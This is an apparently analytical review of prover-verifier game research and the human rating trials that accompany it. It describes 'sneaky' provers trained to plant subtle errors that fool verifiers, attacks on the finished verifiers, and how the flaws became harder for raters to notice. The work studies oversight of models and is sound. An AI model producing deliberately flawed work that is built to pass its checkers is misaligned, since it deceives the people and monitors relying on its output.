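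Such a halt can mean that the verifier has become hard to fool, or that the sneaky prover is too weak an opponent. Work on a similar game suggests that a weak opponent can even do harm. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a "sneaky generator" to turn correct steps into wrong ones and a critic to detect them. They accepted a step as wrong only if another model solved the problem at least 75% of the time when continuing from the original step and never when continuing from the altered one.

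After one round, the researchers' critic judged 76.8% of the steps in a standard test correctly. The updated generator fooled the updated critic only 13.2% of the time, and adding data from this pairing to the critic's training lowered its accuracy to 72.0%. The researchers then paired the same generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. Training on data from that pairing raised the critic's accuracy to 77.7%. They suggest that a critic learns little from a generator that rarely fools it.

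### The size of the verifier

Kirchner and colleagues repeated the training with verifiers of different sizes, measured by pretraining compute as a fraction of the prover's.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training; weak provers and poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Training works in much the same way throughout the range |
| Equal | Accurate provers but poor legibility; the verifier does not become more robust |

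With the smallest verifier, the prover's writing became incoherent. In one solution to the problem about Shawna's father, the prover repeated promises to introduce "useful notations", gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 190 dollars, and ended with an answer of 385. The team suspects that a verifier this weak may be unable to check the solutions.

The failure of the equal-sized verifier is more surprising. The team suggests that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, which would make it hard for the verifier to improve. They don't rule out that the settings were simply wrong for the smallest and largest verifiers, since they had tuned the data mixture only for the one at 1/1,000.

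Later results suggest that equal size may not always be an obstacle. Chen and colleagues started their generator and critic from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the critic still improved. Juneja and colleagues also used two models of equal size. When they enlarged one model at a time, a larger generator helped more than a larger checker, possibly because it produced a wider range of errors. However, both systems judge single steps, and Chen and colleagues first trained their critic on steps that people had marked. Neither result shows that equal size would work for whole solutions marked only by their final answers.

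### Attacks on the finished verifiers

The number of steps in each round could have grown for a reason other than a better verifier. Since the two roles share weights, training the model to be helpful might slow its progress in the sneaky role. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate provers only to attack verifiers from five rounds, using each of the three rewards in turn.

An attack using the main or gated reward counted as successful when 95% of the attacker's answers were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones. An attack that rewarded convincingness alone counted as successful when the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%. Attacks on later verifiers generally took more steps, so shared weights can't explain the whole increase. Larger verifiers were also harder to attack. After round 0, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers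 with 1/100 of the prover's compute. Verifiers with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute remained vulnerable until round 4 to attacks using the main reward and to those using convincingness alone.

These results measure how many steps it takes to find a flaw in the verifier, and a flaw that takes more than 8,000 may still exist. The attackers could learn only from the scores they received. The team did not try white-box attacks, which use a model's internal workings to find its weak points, and they describe their tests as far from complete.

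The team also tested whether the verifier could pick a right solution from *n* solutions to one problem, half of them right and half wrong, all written by the helpful prover. The verifier passed if the solution it scored highest was right. A larger *n* makes the test harder in one respect, because a single wrong solution with an undeserved high score can make the verifier fail. Performance improved over the rounds, but each verifier judged solutions from the prover of its own round, so clearer solutions may account for part of the improvement.

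### Measuring how subtle the flaws became

Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of each sneaky solution to see how the solutions changed. Over the rounds, the average rating of a solution's portions rose, but the rating of its worst portion stayed very low. The solutions still contained a clear flaw, at least to GPT-4, but more of the surrounding work was sound.

Suppose, for illustration, that a solution has ten portions, and GPT-4 rates each sound one 0.9 and each flawed one 0.1. The average rating is 0.58 with four flawed portions and 0.82 with one, but the lowest rating is 0.1 in both cases. The paint solution from round 3, which has one false quotient, is closer to the case with one flawed portion.

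The averages also depend on a solution's length. A five-portion solution with one flaw would average 0.74 on the same scale, and adding five sound portions would raise this to 0.82 without making the flaw any less visible. Kirchner and colleagues do not say how long a portion was or what instructions GPT-4 received. A localised flaw, such as 4 × 50 = 900, may also be easy to notice. In the pilot trial, however, people became less accurate on sneaky solutions over the rounds, which fits with the flaws being harder to see as well as fewer.

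Individual examples from other systems show similar changes. Juneja and colleagues tracked their generator's attempts to insert an error into a step of a die-rolling problem. Early in training, it miscounted the odd faces. Later, it misread the rules of the problem, and towards the end it took a plain average of probabilities where it needed a weighted one.

Kim and Lee give an example from their own version of the game, in which the sneaky model rewrites another model's solution so that the answer is wrong. The problem asks for the total number of books a library lent if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The answer is 168. Before training, the sneaky model reached 168 partway through, called it the correct answer, added another 42 to get 210, and ended by saying that the verifier was sure to be convinced. After eight rounds of training, it correctly calculated 3 × 42 =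 126 but gave that as the answer, leaving out yesterday's books. The untrained model assigned to solve the problem honestly had made the same mistake by accident.

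## Timed trials with human raters

GPT-4's ratings suggest that the sneaky prover's later solutions had fewer bad portions, but they can't show whether people overlook the flaws that remain. To test this, Kirchner and colleagues had contractors grade solutions under time limits in two campaigns. The larger one supports the claims about correctness-only training and the helpful prover. The claim that people got worse at judging sneaky solutions comes only from a small pilot.

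| | Main campaign | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 75, with four later excluded | 10 |
| Time per solution | 45 seconds | 1 minute |
| Writers of the solutions | Starting model, helpful prover, correctness-only prover | Sneaky prover, prover rewarded for convincingness alone, helpful prover trained with an equal-sized verifier |
| Order | Random assignment | Round 0 first, then round 1 and so on, over a month |
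| Judgments | 15,983 | Not stated |

### How the main campaign worked

The solutions answered problems from the GSM8K test set. Some came from the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics but had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. Others came from the helpful prover at the end of each round. The rest came from a prover after 3,000 and 7,000 steps of correctness-only training, which rewards the prover whenever its final answer is right.

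For each prover and problem, the team kept at most one correct and one incorrect solution. In each round, they left out the problems whose 128 solutions were either all correct or all incorrect, which were about a third of the total. Each rater saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training.

Raters had to click "True" or "False" within 45 seconds and guess if they ran out of time. They could not use scratch paper, a calculator, ChatGPT or the internet. The instructions described an AI whose goal was to explain simple problems quickly and legibly, and did not suggest that a solution might be deliberately misleading. That was fair because this campaign contained no sneaky solutions, only correct solutions and mistakes from provers meant to produce correct ones.

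OpenAI paid raters for completing tasks, whether or not they judged correctly, and never told them how they had done. No rater worked more than four hours, a limit meant to prevent learning and fatigue. The 15,983 judgments average about 213 per rater, which would take 2 hours and 40 minutes at the full 45 seconds each.

The team excluded four raters who did no better than chance, which slightly raises the reported average. If the other 71 averaged 80% and these four 50%, including them would lower the overall figure by 1.6 percentage points. The exclusion should not favour one prover over another, because the team assigned solutions at random.

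A trial of this size can detect fairly small differences. If the judgments were split equally among eight groups of solutions, each group would have about 2,000, and an accuracy near 80% would have a margin of error of roughly 2 percentage points. The real margin is somewhat wider because judgments by the same rater or of the same problem tend to be similar.

### A sample task

One task from the campaign involves finding the total weight of a 20-pound container carrying five animals. A pink frog, a blue beetle and a green toad weigh 50 pounds each. The frog weighs 10 pounds less than a yellow snake and 20 pounds more than a red bird.

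The solution starts with the bird, at 50 − 20 = 30 pounds. It then gives the toad and the beetle 50 pounds each and the snake 50 + 10 = 60. The total is 60 + 30 + 50 + 50 + 50 + 20 = 260 pounds, which is right.

The arithmetic is simple, but the comparisons are easy to reverse. "10 pounds less than a yellow snake" describes the frog, so the snake is heavier. A rater who thinks the snake weighs 40 pounds gets a total of 240, and so does a rater who gets the snake right but forgets the container. Either might reject a correct solution. A rater who thinks the bird is heavier than the frog gets 300.

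The writing also makes the solution harder to check. The solution uses "the pink frog is a green toad" to mean that the two weigh the same. It also adds up the final sum from right to left, copying out the remaining numbers each time, where a reader could take three fifties and add 60, 30 and 20. Raters were instructed to be lenient about language and concentrate on the mathematics.

The problem and solution have roughly 250 words, plus the long sum. Reading it all in 45 seconds would require more than 300 words a minute, with no time left for checking. Most raters would have had to skim or choose which steps to check. According to the instructions, raters might not have time to read everything, and this was intentional.

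### Solutions trained only to be correct

The correctness-only prover became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, its solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. Raters could reliably tell the starting model's right solutions from its wrong ones. They were less accurate and took longer when judging the correctness-only prover's solutions.

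OpenAI reported that raters made nearly twice as many errors on "highly optimized" solutions as on "less optimized" ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other* instead reports nearly twice as many errors on solutions from correctness-only training as on those from checkability training. This isn't what OpenAI reported, but it may also be roughly true, since the last helpful prover's solutions were about as easy to judge as the starting model's.

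Kirchner and colleagues plot human accuracy but don't give percentages in the text. The scale on their main chart is labelled from 65% to 85%, so a near doubling of errors could mean a fall from about 85% to about 70%. Half of all blind guesses are right, so such a fall is larger than it looks. A rater who knows the verdict for 70% of solutions and flips a coin for the rest would score 85% on average, while one who knows only 40% would score 70%.

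The time results probably understate the problem. The average time covers only solutions that raters labeled correctly, and it can't exceed 45 seconds, even if a solution would take longer to check.

Some of the decline may come from the choice of problems. A problem remained in the trial only if a prover got it both right and wrong in 128 attempts. As a prover improves, it stops failing on easy problems, so the ones that remain are harder on average. They may also include a larger share of badly written questions, such as the one about cattle stalls, which even a strong model could answer inconsistently. Raters might then do worse with the more accurate prover even if it wrote just as clearly. This bias would disappear if the team had dropped a problem for every prover whenever any one of them got it always right or always wrong, but the description doesn't make clear whether they did.

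The team also grouped solutions by how often the prover solved the problem. Human accuracy fell most on problems that the prover could not solve reliably. This grouping doesn't rule out bias from problem selection, because a problem that a strong prover solves half the time is probably harder than one that a weak prover solves half the time. But problem selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the prover's style had changed greatly and readers would struggle with unintelligible working on any problem.

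### Solutions from the helpful prover

With the helpful prover, raters became more accurate and faster over the rounds, and its solutions remained coherent. By the last round, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and correct far more often, though less often than the correctness-only prover's.

The improvement is therefore relative to earlier rounds. The last round only matched the starting model, so provers from earlier rounds must have been harder to judge than that model. Checkability training produced a more accurate prover without a lasting loss of legibility, which is useful even though people found its solutions no easier to check than the original ones.

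The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, so the problems left in the trial should have become harder, yet raters did better. Because this possible bias in the choice of problems would have made raters do worse, their improvement with the helpful prover is more convincing than the size of the decline under correctness-only training.

OpenAI's example about Shawna's father shows the change in style. The starting model takes two lines to give Shawna's age as 3² = 9 and her father's as 9 × 5 = 45. The helpful prover from round 5 first restates that Aliya is 3, then quotes each relationship from the problem before using it. This is tedious, but a reader can check each line against the question.

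Kirchner and colleagues report only the average accuracy over right and wrong solutions, so the improvement could have come from raters becoming more trusting and accepting many more right solutions, even if they also missed more wrong ones.

### The pilot with sneaky solutions

The pilot came before the main campaign. Ten raters had one minute per solution and judged a fairly high proportion of the sneaky solutions correctly, but that proportion fell over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues call the campaign "potentially flawed", mainly because the raters saw the rounds in order over a month.

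Published examples suggest why accuracy was high at first. In one problem, John finishes three exams in three hours. He spends 45 minutes on the first and twice as long on the second, so the third must take 45 minutes. A sneaky solution from round 0 adds 45 and 90 to get 110, multiplies 3 by 60 to get 150, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. All three results are wrong, so a rater who checks any one of them will see that the solution is flawed.

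Some of the later solutions were not subtle. In a problem from round 3, Bart burns 5 logs a day from November 1 through February 28, and each tree gives 75 logs. He burns 600 logs over 120 days, so he needs 8 trees. The sneaky solution counts 11 days in November, subtracts 11 from 28 to get 14, and later divides 70 by 75 to get 16.6667. The same round also produced the paint solution, which has a single wrong quotient. A rater's accuracy on a round depends on its mix of obvious and subtle errors, so a moderate fall in accuracy is more plausible than a collapse.

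### How the order could bias the result

Because the raters saw later rounds later in the month, a change in their accuracy could come from the solutions or from the raters. Fatigue would lower accuracy in the later rounds, which would exaggerate the effect of subtler flaws and could produce a decline even if the flaws had not changed. Practice, however, would usually make raters better at finding errors, so the observed effect would be smaller than the real one.

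These invented figures show how the effects could combine. All are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, from the first round to the last.

| Case | Effect of subtler flaws | Effect of order | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order effect | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Learning | −10 | +6 | −4 |
| Fatigue | −10 | −6 | −16 |
| Fatigue alone | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The top and bottom rows have the same observed change, so someone who saw only that number could not tell whether the prover had become better at hiding flaws or the raters had become bored.

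Learning doesn't always help, either. A rater who spends the first week catching false sums such as 45 + 90 = 110 may get into the habit of checking only the arithmetic. That rater will miss the error in a later solution that gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15. A rater who saw only the later solutions might have caught it, so the practice itself contributes to the fall in accuracy.

The same pilot campaign included solutions from the prover rewarded for convincingness alone, also in order of rounds. Raters' accuracy on these did not change significantly from round 0 to round 2. This is some evidence against fatigue as the main cause of the fall on sneaky solutions, since one might expect fatigue to cause a similar fall here.

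This is weak evidence, because a real change can easily go undetected with only ten raters. If they made 300 judgments per round in total, a fall of about 6 percentage points between two rounds could be due to chance. The solutions might also have become clearer as the raters became tired, so that the two effects cancelled out. For the same reasons, the lack of a significant change doesn't prove that rewarding convincingness alone has no effect on legibility.

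The GPT-4 ratings provide separate support, since a model doesn't get tired over a month and its average rating of the sneaky solutions still rose. It seems more likely than not that the later sneaky solutions were harder for people, but the pilot can't show by how much. Including sneaky solutions in the main campaign would have been a better test, because random assignment there would have prevented the order from favouring any round.

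The pilot also can't show whether sneaky solutions are harder to judge than the helpful prover's. The two campaigns had different raters and time limits, and the pilot may have had a different share of wrong solutions. A suspicious rater does well if most solutions are wrong, which could help explain the high accuracy on the sneaky ones.

The abstract mentions none of this. It reports the fall in accuracy on sneaky solutions alongside the rise on helpful ones, as if the evidence for both were equally good. The introduction does the same, and the warning appears only in the results section, some figure captions and an appendix. OpenAI's public summary omits the warning and describes the sneaky solutions as ones that "initially confuse human evaluators". That description is odd because people in the trial did best on the earliest rounds.

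The human results for the helpful prover trained with an equal-sized verifier also come only from the pilot, so the poor legibility reported for that prover should be read with the same caution. Kirchner and colleagues did not test the correctness-gated reward on people, because training with it had gone badly.

### What counted as a correct judgment

Scoring by the final answer alone can conflict with the instruction to judge the whole solution, as in the starting model's solution about Shawna. It squares Aliya's age to get Shawna's, although the problem says Shawna is three times as old. The result is right only because Aliya is 3. A rater could reasonably object to this step, and the team would have counted the objection as an error.

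The conflict probably affects some provers more than others. Suppose the step-error rates that Uesato and colleagues found applied here, and a perfect checker judged equal numbers of right-answer and wrong-answer solutions. The share of judgments scored as errors would be half of each step-error rate, or 9.9% for the model that had learned from final answers and 5.7% for the one that had imitated human-written steps. The scoring alone would produce this gap of about 4 percentage points.

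The starting model had learned from human-written mathematics, while the correctness-only prover had learned from final answers, so a similar gap could explain part of the extra errors on correctness-only solutions. It is unlikely to explain all of them if errors really rose from about 15% to nearly 30%. Raters in a hurry may also have missed many of the bad steps, in which case the scoring would have penalised them less often.

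The scoring could also be too generous. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most research of this kind, including the OpenAI study, measures whether judges reach the right verdict, not whether they find the real flaw. In the paint problem, a rater who missed the false quotient would still be counted as successful if they clicked "False" because of the misdescribed rounding, a vague suspicion or a guess.

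Recchia and colleagues built their collection of expert-marked solutions so that researchers could score the verdict and the reason separately. In one of their programming tests, every argument has the right conclusion about whether a program works but the wrong reasons for it. They used the collection to test models, not people, but researchers could ask raters in a human trial to point to the faulty line. Without such a question, it is hard to know whether the raters in either campaign understood what was wrong.

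### The effect of the time limit

Neither campaign tested the same solutions under different time limits. The pilot allowed 15 seconds more than the main campaign, but the raters and most of the solutions were different, so comparing the two cannot show whether extra time helps.

A longer time limit would help show why raters struggled with correctness-only solutions. A few more minutes should remove most of the difference if the problem was the solutions' length, but would help less if the reasoning was impossible to follow. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy under a time limit is only one of many ways to measure legibility.

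The same uncertainty affects false acceptances in the pilot. A rater who accepts the paint solution may have read the false quotient and believed it, or may have skipped it. If the rater skipped it, the sneaky prover gained little from making the error subtle, because the rater would also have missed an obvious error in the same line. Recording how far each rater had read would distinguish the two cases.

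Setting a short time limit on easy problems can simulate checking work that is too hard for the rater, but lack of time and lack of ability may cause different mistakes. A hurried rater can recognize an invalid division once someone points it out, while a rater who doesn't understand the mathematics may still be unsure.

### Later trials

Kirchner and colleagues called for larger and more systematic studies of how people judge solutions from capable models. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published another human trial of solutions from a trained sneaky prover. Kim and Lee instruct their helpful prover to make its work easy for "a human or verifier" to check, but the verifier in their game is a model.

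The most similar later study seems to be *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), in which 19 undergraduates judged model responses to 40 competition-style problems, harder than those in GSM8K. The students had first passed a placement test in mathematics and English reading. Each judged 16 responses, half in each of two formats, and the researchers mixed the formats to avoid the kind of order effect that occurred in the OpenAI pilot. But the study aimed to find which automatic raters agree best with people, and the responses did not come from a model trained to deceive them.

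## Which planted errors people miss in school-level solutions

Raters' average accuracy over a whole round of solutions doesn't show which mistakes they caught. Kirchner and colleagues published a few of their sneaky solutions, which show what sort of flaws the training produced, but did not break down human accuracy by kind of error. The best evidence on how people cope with different flaws comes from a classroom trial that used nine known kinds of error, with one error in each flawed solution.

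### Flaws in the published examples

The oddest example comes from early in round 1. Alex makes 120 glasses of lemonade and sells 60% of them, so he has 48 left. Instead of a calculation, the sneaky solution contains a discussion of the meaning of the word "lemonade", speculation that relatives may have pressured Alex, and a remark that the solution is wrong. It ends with the claim that 120 glasses "would only be 40%". The verifier gave this solution a high score, but a person would need only a few seconds to reject it.

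The solutions to the exam problem from round 0 and the firewood problem from round 3 show working that a rater can check. The first gives 33 minutes instead of 45, and the second gives 17 trees instead of 8. The table lists the false steps in each.

| Problem | What the solution does | What is right | Kind of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 45 + 90 = 110 | 135 | Arithmetic |
| Exams | Gives the third exam as 3 hours | All three exams took 3 hours | Misread text |
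| Exams | 3 × 60 = 150 | 180 | Arithmetic |
| Exams | 150 − 110 = 33 | 40 | Arithmetic |
| Firewood | Gives November 11 days | 30 days | False fact |
| Firewood | Leaves out December and January | 62 more days | Omission |
| Firewood | Subtracts one month's days from another's | Add them | Wrong operation |
| Firewood | 28 − 11 = 14 | 17 | Arithmetic |
| Firewood | 70 ÷ 75 = 16.6667 | 0.93 | Arithmetic |

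By this count, the later solution has more flaws than the earlier one, and "subtle" describes neither well. Anyone who reads the line about November will object to it, and 70 divided by 75 can't be more than 1. The word better suits the paint solution, which has a single false quotient. Kirchner and colleagues describe the flaw in one of their examples as an incorrect translation of words into equations, which a reader can find only by rereading the question.

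The final answers in the exam and firewood solutions are more deceptive. A 33-minute exam and 17 trees for a winter's firewood are both believable, so a rater who asks only whether the answer sounds reasonable would accept them. Other quick checks would expose the errors, since the three exams would total 168 minutes, not 180, and 17 trees would provide enough logs for 255 days.

In the firewood solution, the division error also hides the error in counting days. At 14 days, Bart needs only 70 logs, which is less than one tree provides. Correct division would have led to an answer of one tree for the whole winter, which would have made many readers suspicious. The wrong quotient makes the answer believable. Training may have favoured such combinations because they scored well, but one example can't establish that.

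### One flaw is harder to catch than several

A rater has to find only one flaw to reject a solution, so a prover that makes fewer mistakes gives the rater fewer chances to reject it. Suppose a reader notices each flaw with probability 0.4, independently of the others. The chance of missing all *k* flaws is 0.6^*k*, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.6^*k*, which is 87% with four flaws and 40% with one.

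A hurried rater may also skip lines. If the rater has a 50% chance of reading each line, the probability of noticing each flaw falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

| Number of flaws | Caught when reading every line | Caught when reading about half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 64% | 36% |
| 4 | 87% | 59% |

A checker who skips half the lines is half as likely to catch a single flaw, but only about a third less likely to catch at least one of four. A time limit should therefore help a prover more when its solutions have one local flaw than when they have several. If GPT-4's ratings are roughly accurate, the sneaky prover's solutions moved toward having one local flaw over the rounds.

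These numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. At one extreme, 40% of readers might redo every calculation and catch every error, while the rest catch none. A solution with four arithmetic errors would then be no easier to catch than a solution with one. The exam solution, with three arithmetic errors, is closer to this case than the firewood solution, which has several kinds of flaws. But a reader who notices something odd may check the rest more carefully, which makes several flaws even easier to catch. Flaws also differ greatly in how visible they are. An 11-day November probably alerts readers more reliably than several small addition errors.

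Readers also object to correct lines. Suppose a solution has ten lines, and the reader wrongly objects to each correct line with probability 0.05. The reader will reject 40% of correct solutions, 62% of solutions with one flaw and 90% of those with four. The rejection rate is therefore 50 percentage points higher for solutions with four flaws than for correct ones, but only 22 points higher for solutions with one. The reader could reject fewer correct solutions by objecting less often, but would then miss more single flaws.

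### Nine kinds of planted error

To test people on single errors, researchers need solutions in which they know what is wrong and where. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a collection, built for testing models. The researchers defined nine types of error based on earlier research and practical examples, then had GPT-4 rewrite correct solutions so that one step contained one error of a given type. Half of the 1,800 cases use problems from GSM8K and half from the harder MathQA.

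The examples below are invented. Most use a problem from the classroom trial, in which a bathroom has ten 6-inch tiles along its width and twenty along its length. The bathroom measures 5 feet by 10 feet, so its area is 50 square feet.

| Type | Example | What a reader must compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 5 × 10 = 45 | Nothing else; redoing the sum is enough |
| Counting | Counts Monday to Friday as four days | The things to be counted |
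| Unit conversion | Divides 60 inches by 10 to get feet | Knowledge that a foot has 12 inches |
| Context value | Uses 8-inch tiles | The problem |
| Hallucination | Subtracts 4 square feet for a bathtub | The problem, which has no bathtub |
| Operator | Adds 5 and 10 instead of multiplying | What the step is meant to find |
| Formula confusion | Uses the formula for the perimeter | What the question asks for |
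| Contradictory step | Finds a width of 5 feet, then uses 6 | An earlier line |
| Missing step | Finds the width and gives it as the answer | A plan of the whole solution |

A reader who redoes every calculation but never looks back at the problem would catch the first of these and miss most of the others. Someone who compares every number with the problem would catch the wrong tile size and the bathtub error, but might accept 5 × 10 = 45. A missing step may be the hardest to see, because every line on the page can be true. These predictions come from the definitions, though, and people may behave differently. For example, readers who have already worked out roughly what the solution should contain may easily catch a missing step.

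Some of the labels are also uncertain. Three people checked 180 of the cases and found that 92.5% met the instructions exactly. If that rate holds for all the cases, about one in thirteen has the wrong kind of error or some other fault. The error types overlap, so a solution that fails to convert inches to feet could be labelled as either a missing step or a unit error.

GPT-4 wrote these errors to fit a definition and, unlike the sneaky prover, was not rewarded in training for fooling a checker. The errors therefore test how people handle isolated flaws, not how well people resist a model that has learned which flaws fool them.

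### A trial without a time limit

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used this collection to test 129 undergraduates at two American universities. They dropped four who were unusually fast or slow, leaving 125. All had completed at least one mathematics course beyond high school, so they could easily have solved the problems.

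The researchers used 50 flawed solutions of each type and 50 correct ones. All were solutions to GSM8K problems and had four to seven steps. Each student saw ten solutions, one with each type of error and one correct. Students marked each solution as correct or incorrect and, if they marked it incorrect, typed the number of the faulty step. They worked in a classroom with no time limit but could not change an answer after submitting it.

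Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned each student to one of four displays. The first showed ordinary text, the second revealed the text one step at a time, the third set out the reasoning as simplified computer code, and the fourth drew it as a diagram with arrows connecting the quantities. The last three had buttons for moving through the solution, a summary of the problem's numbers next to the working, and a fixed colour for each quantity.

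| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step correctly located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text in steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students with each of the three interactive displays gave significantly more correct verdicts than those with ordinary text, but the differences among the three displays were not significant. Each display changed several things at once, so the trial can't show whether the buttons, colours, summary or layout made the difference.

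The students who read ordinary text are the most comparable to OpenAI's raters. They had no time limit and still got more than a quarter of their verdicts wrong. On average, they spent about a minute on each solution, close to the limits that Kirchner and colleagues imposed. Unlimited time did not lead these students, who had volunteered for an exercise with little at stake, to check everything. Time pressure therefore can't be the only reason that people overlook errors in simple problems.

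### Nine wrong solutions in every ten

These percentages are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who clicked "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any group. The comparison is a little unfair, because a student who expected about half the solutions to be wrong would hesitate to reject nine out of ten. Still, 73.5% is a worse result than it would be with equal numbers of correct and flawed solutions.

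The students' overall accuracy gives a range for how many flaws they caught. With ordinary text, they averaged 7.35 correct verdicts out of ten. They therefore caught between 6.35 of the nine flawed solutions (71%), if they always judged the one correct solution rightly, and 7.35 (82%), if they always judged it wrongly. This means they accepted between 18% and 29% of the flawed solutions. With the diagram, the same calculation gives between 5% and 16%.

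The figures are less useful for estimating false rejections. Each student saw only one correct solution, so if the groups were equal in size, each display produced about 31 verdicts on correct solutions. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points. A display that only made students more suspicious would have raised their scores on this mix of solutions, and the trial was unlikely to detect the resulting increase in false rejections.

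Greater suspicion is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it doesn't help anyone find the faulty step. The share of correctly located errors rose from 66.1% with ordinary text to 85.2% with the diagram, a larger gain than in the verdicts. Guessing among four to seven steps would succeed 14% to 25% of the time.

The location figures also show that some students gave the right verdict for the wrong reason. It isn't clear whether the 66.1% is a share of all flawed solutions or only of those that students rejected. If it covers all of them, students rejected at least 71% but located the error in only 66%. If it covers only the rejected ones, students pointed to the wrong step in about a third of their rejections. Recchia and colleagues warned about this problem when they argued for scoring the verdict and the reason separately. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because a missing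 step has no line to point to, and a student could reasonably blame either of two lines that contradict each other.

Zhou and colleagues report the same test result, H(3) = 13.12 with *p* = 0.004, for the differences in verdicts, in location and in time. This is probably a copying error, because three different measurements are very unlikely to produce the same value to two decimal places. The follow-up comparisons have different values for verdicts and location, and they support the main findings on both. The result for time is the least credible, because no pair of displays differed significantly and the largest gap was about 7 seconds, with standard deviations of around 40.

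### Which types the students missed

Every student judged one solution with each type of error, so the trial could in principle show which types people miss most, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this. They compared the four displays within each type. Students were more accurate with the interactive displays for most types, but the differences among the displays were not statistically significant for any of the nine.

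They conclude that the interactive displays help with errors in general, not just certain types. That may be true, but the lack of significant differences is poor evidence for it. With about 31 students per display and one solution of each type per student, two displays near 80% would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for a simple test to detect the difference. A diagram might help a great deal with missing steps and hardly at all with false sums, and these tests could easily miss this.

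Comparing types with each other would be easier, because combining the four displays gives 125 verdicts on each type. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so a test on these data could detect large differences between types. It would also help that the same people judged every type. Until someone runs such a test, any ranking of the nine types by how often people miss them is guesswork.

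A ranking would also be limited because Zhou and colleagues gave each type equal weight, while mistakes outside an experiment don't occur in equal numbers. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) used 1,002 wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, described as student attempts, each labelled by the kind of mistake it contains.

| Kind of mistake | Share |
|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the question | 28.6% |
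| Extra or missing quantity | 24.0% |
| Missing or wrong factual knowledge | 14.0% |
| Calculation error | 12.8% |
| None of the listed kinds | 8.7% |
| Reaching the right answer, then continuing | 7.0% |
| Unit conversion | 5.0% |

More than half of these mistakes involve misunderstanding the question or using the wrong set of quantities. Only about one in eight is a calculation error, so a checker who only redoes the sums would miss most of the mistakes.

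The list also includes continuing past the right answer, which Li and colleagues don't have as a separate type. Kim and Lee's sneaky model did this before training, when it reached the correct total of 168 library books and then added another 42. A reader who knows the right answer may see it in the working and stop reading before the error.

### Errors that models miss

Far more evidence exists on how models handle each type of error. Li and colleagues tested several models on their 1,800 flawed solutions, with tasks such as deciding whether a solution had an error, finding the faulty step and correcting it. The table shows the share of flawed solutions that GPT-4 recognised as flawed, averaged over four tasks, and the same share averaged across all six general-purpose models.

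| Type | GPT-4 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| Contradictory step | 93.4% | 61.7% |
| Missing step | 93.5% | 63.8% |
| Counting | 95.5% | 56.9% |
| Hallucination | 96.8% | 68.2% |
| Context value | 98.6% | 64.8% |
| Unit conversion | 98.8% | 53.5% |
| Operator | 98.8% | 68.2% |
| Formula confusion | 99.5% | 64.5% |

GPT-4 missed nearly a third of the calculation errors, but no more than 7% of any other type. These results are from a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and are weak evidence of what models can detect in December 2026. They are still useful as an example of a checker whose weaknesses are known for each type of error.

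These figures come only from flawed solutions, so the same caution about suspicious checkers applies. When asked to find the faulty step in GSM8K solutions, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 identified 91.4% of them as flawed but located the right step in only 18.4%. Li and colleagues ran a separate test with equal numbers of correct and flawed solutions, where the model's results depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. With the shortest instructions, it called almost every solution correct.

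Noticing an error is also different from identifying it. Models asked to name the type of error noticed a problem in 76% of the solutions with a missing step, but named the type correctly in only 2.9%. GPT-3.5 most often labelled the missing steps as calculation errors. A person who senses that something is wrong might make a similar mistake and recheck calculations that are all correct.

Li and colleagues also compared complete flawed solutions with versions that stopped at the faulty step. The commercial models were better at detecting and correcting the error in the shortened versions. In the complete solutions, the later lines may have made the error harder to catch by building consistently on the false result, as in the paint solution. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison with people, although it would be simple to do.

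### Why people may have different weak spots

People don't necessarily miss calculation errors just because a model scores low on them. Li and colleagues attribute the models' weakness to their limited ability to calculate. An undergraduate can easily add 45 and 90, and will see that 110 is wrong if they do the sum. But a tired or bored person may skip that line, whereas a model receives every line of the solution as input.

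A hurried rater and a model from 2023 may still miss some of the same errors. OpenAI's raters had no calculator or scratch paper, and dividing 1,150 by 400 in one's head takes much of 45 seconds. The rater could accept 3.25 for lack of time, and the model could accept it for lack of skill. More time would help the rater and a calculator would help both, but neither would help a reader who has misunderstood the question in the same way as the writer.

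Checking a solution also takes more than the ability to solve the problem. Srivatsa and colleagues asked six models to find the first mistake in each of the 1,002 wrong solutions. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, found it 54.5% of the time without help and 63.6% of the time when shown a correct solution, compared with 18.3% for a random choice. Across models, solving a problem was only weakly related to finding the mistake in a wrong solution to it.

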